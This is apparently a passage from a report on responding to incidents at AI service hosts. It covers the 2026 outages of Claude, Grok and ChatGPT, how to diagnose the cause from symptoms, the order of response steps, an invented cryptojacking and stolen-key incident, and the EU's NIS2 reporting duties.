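| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" | Whose infrastructure failed |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis | What failed there |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | 15:17, then more errors until 16:55 | A routing error | The cause of the later errors |

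The problems with Claude and Grok may well have had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre, which is in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). But Anthropic did not say whether its problem was related.

There is less reason to connect ChatGPT's outage with the other two. It began more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different cause. CircleID says that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare reported no major incidents at the time. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's public record showed no matching incident.

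The timing of the outages alone proves little. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the services failed independently and at random times, both would be down at once for about three minutes in 90 days. ChatGPT's routing error alone overlapped with Claude's outage for 34 minutes, as much overlap as this estimate predicts for three years. But real failures cluster in busy hours and after software changes, and people remember the rare overlaps more than the many days without one.

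None of the stated causes is an attack, but the companies published too little for an outsider to rule one out. An operator using Grok as its backup for Claude would have lost both that morning. Operators should therefore ask each model provider which data centres it depends on, and choose a backup that uses different ones.

### From symptom to cause

Each symptom in the table below has at least one innocent explanation. The last column gives the measurement that best separates the causes.

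| Symptom | Likely causes | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers at normal traffic | Prompts that draw long answers; a full KV cache; a miner; a faulty GPU or update | Tokens per answer and number of preemptions. If both are normal, run a timed test job on each GPU |
| Errors on every model at once | A flood; a network or data-centre fault; a broken login service | Incoming traffic just before the first error, measured at the network's edge |
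| Rising bill at normal user numbers | A stolen key; hostile text in a web page; a software change that lengthens prompts | The provider's request count against the application's own. If they match, tokens per request for each document and software version |
| High power at low reported GPU load | A miner with falsified readings; work on the CPU; a faulty sensor | A timed test job, and the connections the network switch recorded |
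| Many "too many requests" errors for one customer | A program stuck in a retry loop; a stolen customer key; real growth | The addresses and programs that use the key |
| A gateway contacts an unfamiliar address | An intruder; a new software component | The release record, and a disk copy examined on another machine |

Traffic also rises during outages that no attacker caused, because customers' programs retry failed requests. An hour into an outage, these retries may look like a flood. If traffic rose before the first errors, a flood or a rush of real users is likely. If the errors came first, the extra traffic is probably retries. This comparison works only if the clocks on the gateway, the model servers and the network equipment are synchronized.

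The team should also list everything that changed in the previous day, including changes by the host and the model provider. If answers slowed down two minutes after an update, undoing the update is a quick way to test whether it caused the slowdown. Even if answers speed up again, the team can't rule out an attack, since an attacker may have supplied the update.

Some measures make sense before anyone knows the cause. Lowering the spending limit on an API key reduces the loss whether the cause is a thief, a poisoned page or a programming mistake, and the operator can reverse it in a minute. Erasing a server is irreversible and destroys evidence, so it should wait for a diagnosis.

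### What to do first, and why

The NIST guidance names the results a response should achieve but sets no fixed sequence of steps. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, to cover in a single document. The guidance also has no steps specific to AI services. In May 2026, Nelson was still asking in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which incidents would justify adding some. NIST's security profile for AI was still a draft when Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarised a January 2026 meeting about it in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. The order below applies the general guidance to an intruder in a GPU cluster.

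One person should lead the response and keep a log of who did what and when. Nelson and colleagues accept even a paper logbook. The team should talk by phone or in a separate chat system, because an intruder with stolen staff passwords may be reading the usual chat. If there are several problems, the team should deal first with the one that does the most harm per hour, even if it noticed another earlier.

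**The team should preserve the evidence before restarting a machine.** Restarting erases the memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder's programs and connections. The team should copy the memory and disk, then save the cloud, gateway and network logs before the systems delete them. If the machine is virtual, its host can often copy it from outside, where a rootkit can't interfere. Few malware cases reach a court, so Nelson and colleagues don't expect formal evidence handling every time. A 15-minute limit on this work is reasonable, since that delay costs $480 at the $32 a minute of abuse that Brucato estimates. If data is leaving the network, the team should cut the connection first. That leaves the memory intact, though some malware may delete itself when it loses contact.

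Some teams leave the intruder connected to learn more. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder can use the delay to reach other systems, and advise consulting lawyers before trying it. On a cluster that holds provider keys, the extra information is rarely worth the risk.

The team should cut outgoing connections at the switch or the cloud firewall, because an intruder with full control of a machine can undo a rule on the machine itself. The block stops malware from earning mining income, receiving new commands or sending out more data. It must be in place before anyone installs new keys, because malware on the machine could send those out too. It doesn't stop a thief who has already copied a key from using it elsewhere.

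**Revoking keys from a clean machine.** In Microsoft's RAGFlow case, the altered application copied each new key as an administrator entered it. Administrators should therefore revoke and replace keys from a computer that has never connected to the cluster. They should revoke every key the affected machines could read, including those with no sign of misuse, and put the replacements only on rebuilt machines. Automatic revocation may already have disabled one key, but the intruder probably took the others from the same place.

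The order of steps matters only when one depends on another. Revoking keys doesn't alter the evidence on the server, so one person can revoke them while another copies the server's memory.

**Responders should find every copy of the stolen secrets.** The same key may be in another application's settings, a build system, a backup or an engineer's laptop. Programs that still use the key will fail once it is revoked, and a hurried team may be tempted to reactivate it. A password that several systems share needs changing on all of them. The search should also cover anything the intruder created with the stolen secrets, such as new users and keys. Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for signs of intrusion on likely targets as well as known ones, because the incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere after a superficial search.

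**Rebuilding machines whose boot image may have changed.** If the intruder has altered the files a machine loads at start-up, as SANSAR did, the team should reinstall the system from a copy that predates the intrusion, so it first has to estimate when the intruder got in. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. If the intruder is highly skilled and their methods remain partly unknown, they say the hardware may need replacing. That would be very expensive for a GPU cluster, so it makes sense only with evidence of changes below the operating system, for example in the software built into a circuit board.

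**The operator should restore the service in stages.** It has to close the intruder's way in before it reconnects anything. It can then restore the login and gateway, add one model server with low spending limits and a small share of customers, and compare power use, connections and bills with normal values for a few hours. If the intruder still has access, the first stage exposes only a few new keys. While capacity is limited, load shedding can reserve it for the most important customers. Staging lengthens the outage for everyone else, and managers will press for a faster return, so the operator should agree on the stages beforehand.

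A flood with no break-in needs a much shorter response, because there is no intruder to remove and nothing to rebuild. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to act against large floods, which saves the team from having to find someone at night who can approve it.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

The company, events and times in this example are invented. A company runs a chatbot on one server with eight H100 GPUs. The server also runs an AI gateway, which sends difficult questions to a rented model. At 2:00 on a Saturday, an intruder gets in through the gateway's test function and starts mining. The intruder also copies and sells the model provider's key, and from 6:00 the buyers run up charges of $32 a minute. The key has a billing alert but no hard limit, and the alert goes to an office mailbox that nobody reads at weekends.

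The table values the mining at $33.44 an hour, the median rent for eight H100s in Basu's data. It leaves out staff time and lost business.

| Sunday | What the team finds and does | Mining loss so far | Key loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An engineer sees that the server draws 6,300 watts, although its own readings account for only 2,700 | $1,070 | $53,760 |
| 10:30 | The switch shows a connection that the server doesn't list. With two mismatches, the team declares an incident and copies the memory and disk | $1,087 | $54,720 |
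| 11:00 | The team blocks the server's connections. The mining ends and the chatbot goes offline | $1,104 | $55,680 |
| 12:00 | A list of the server's secrets includes the provider's key. The provider has counted 640,000 requests since Saturday, but the gateway sent only 60,000. An administrator revokes the key from a clean laptop | $1,104 | $57,600 |
| 13:00 | The provider's count is still rising, because the seller has switched to a second key that the intruder created. The team blocks all model calls from the account | $1,104 | $59,520 |
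| 15:00 | The team finds the stolen key's other copy in a build system, and changes that system's passwords too | $1,104 | $59,520 |
| 18:00 | A rebuilt server, with the test function closed, passes its checks and serves 10% of customers | $1,104 | $59,520 |

On Monday at 9:00, after a quiet night, the company reopens the chatbot to everyone.

The team had a power meter, so it noticed the mining first, but the stolen key cost 54 times as much. By 11:00 the mining was over, and the incident could have seemed finished. If a second person had revoked the server's keys and blocked the account's model calls at 10:30, the company would have saved $4,800, more than four times the total mining loss. A hard spending limit of $1,000 a day on the account would have saved far more, by keeping the key loss to about $2,000 over the two days.

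### Who has to report under NIS2

The main reporting duty for hosts in the EU comes from the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2. It covers organisations in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers. A table from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classes large cloud and data-centre providers as "essential" and medium-sized ones as "important", and leaves small ones out of scope.

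A covered organisation has to report a *significant* incident to its national authority or response team in three steps, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises in a timeline:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an early warning that states whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and, where relevant, whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the attacker.
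3. Within one month of that notification, a final report. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with it.

The 24-hour deadline for the early warning runs from when a first assessment makes the organisation reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. A single odd reading is not enough. In the invented incident, that point would probably be 10:30 on Sunday, so the early warning would be due by 10:30 on Monday. According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident. It is therefore better to send a short early warning on time, with the cause listed as unknown, than a late one with a full diagnosis.

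An implementing regulation from the European Union defines "significant" for cloud and data-centre providers. Any one of these conditions is enough.

| Condition | Cloud provider | Data-centre provider |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes | Any length |
| Reduced availability | More than an hour for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is fewer | More than an hour |
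| Compromised data | Any, if the provider suspects a malicious act | Any, if the provider suspects a malicious act |
| Direct financial loss | Over €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | The same |
| Break-in | Suspected malicious access that could severely disrupt operations | The same |

The outage conditions apply to faults as well as attacks, so a host can't postpone its report until it knows which one caused the outage. The loss includes overtime, investigators, lawyers, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not fines. Two or more smaller incidents within six months count as one if they have the same apparent cause and together exceed the loss threshold. This rule could apply to a host that keeps losing money through the same leaked key.

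Operators are harder to classify. NIS2's definition of a cloud service requires on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", as reproduced in Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024). A company that rents out GPUs clearly fits. One that sells access to its own model through an API may fit too, and should get legal advice before an incident. A shop that uses a rented model in its support assistant doesn't become a cloud provider by doing so, though NIS2 may cover it for another reason, such as running an online marketplace.

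### Attacks that fall outside NIS2

Many attacks on AI services don't reach these thresholds. A host doesn't have to report a flood that its filters stop, a flood that slows the service for 20 minutes, or a phishing email that nobody falls for. Denial of wallet through valid accounts involves no break-in, so a host usually has to report it only if the loss or disruption is large enough.

LLMjacking with a copied key can stay below the limit for a long time. At $46,080 a day, the charges take nearly 11 days to reach $500,000, and slightly longer to reach €500,000 if a euro is worth more than a dollar. If the key only runs models, the thief can do little to disrupt the owner's operations, unless using up the quota stops an important service. But a thief with an administrator key could shut down the whole account.

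Cryptojacking on a host's own cluster is probably reportable even when the loss is small, because an intruder who can run programs on every machine could also shut those machines down. The hypothetical incident would meet the break-in condition if the company were a covered cloud provider, despite a loss of only about $60,000. If the intruder enters a customer's badly configured cluster and gets no further, the incident is mainly the customer's, and a customer outside the listed sectors has no duty under NIS2.

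Other duties can still apply. If the intruder read customers' prompts or other personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the organisation responsible for the data, however small, to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A host that only processes the data for an operator must inform the operator without undue delay, and the operator may need the host's details of the theft for its own report. Contracts often add shorter deadlines.

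The EU is trying to simplify incident reporting. In May 2026, national authorities agreed on common forms, which the European Commission plans to make mandatory, according to its *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The proposed Digital Omnibus would add a single place to send reports but leave the NIS2 thresholds and deadlines unchanged, as the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the proposal is not yet law. Until it is, a host may have to report one incident separately to its cybersecurity and data-protection authorities.
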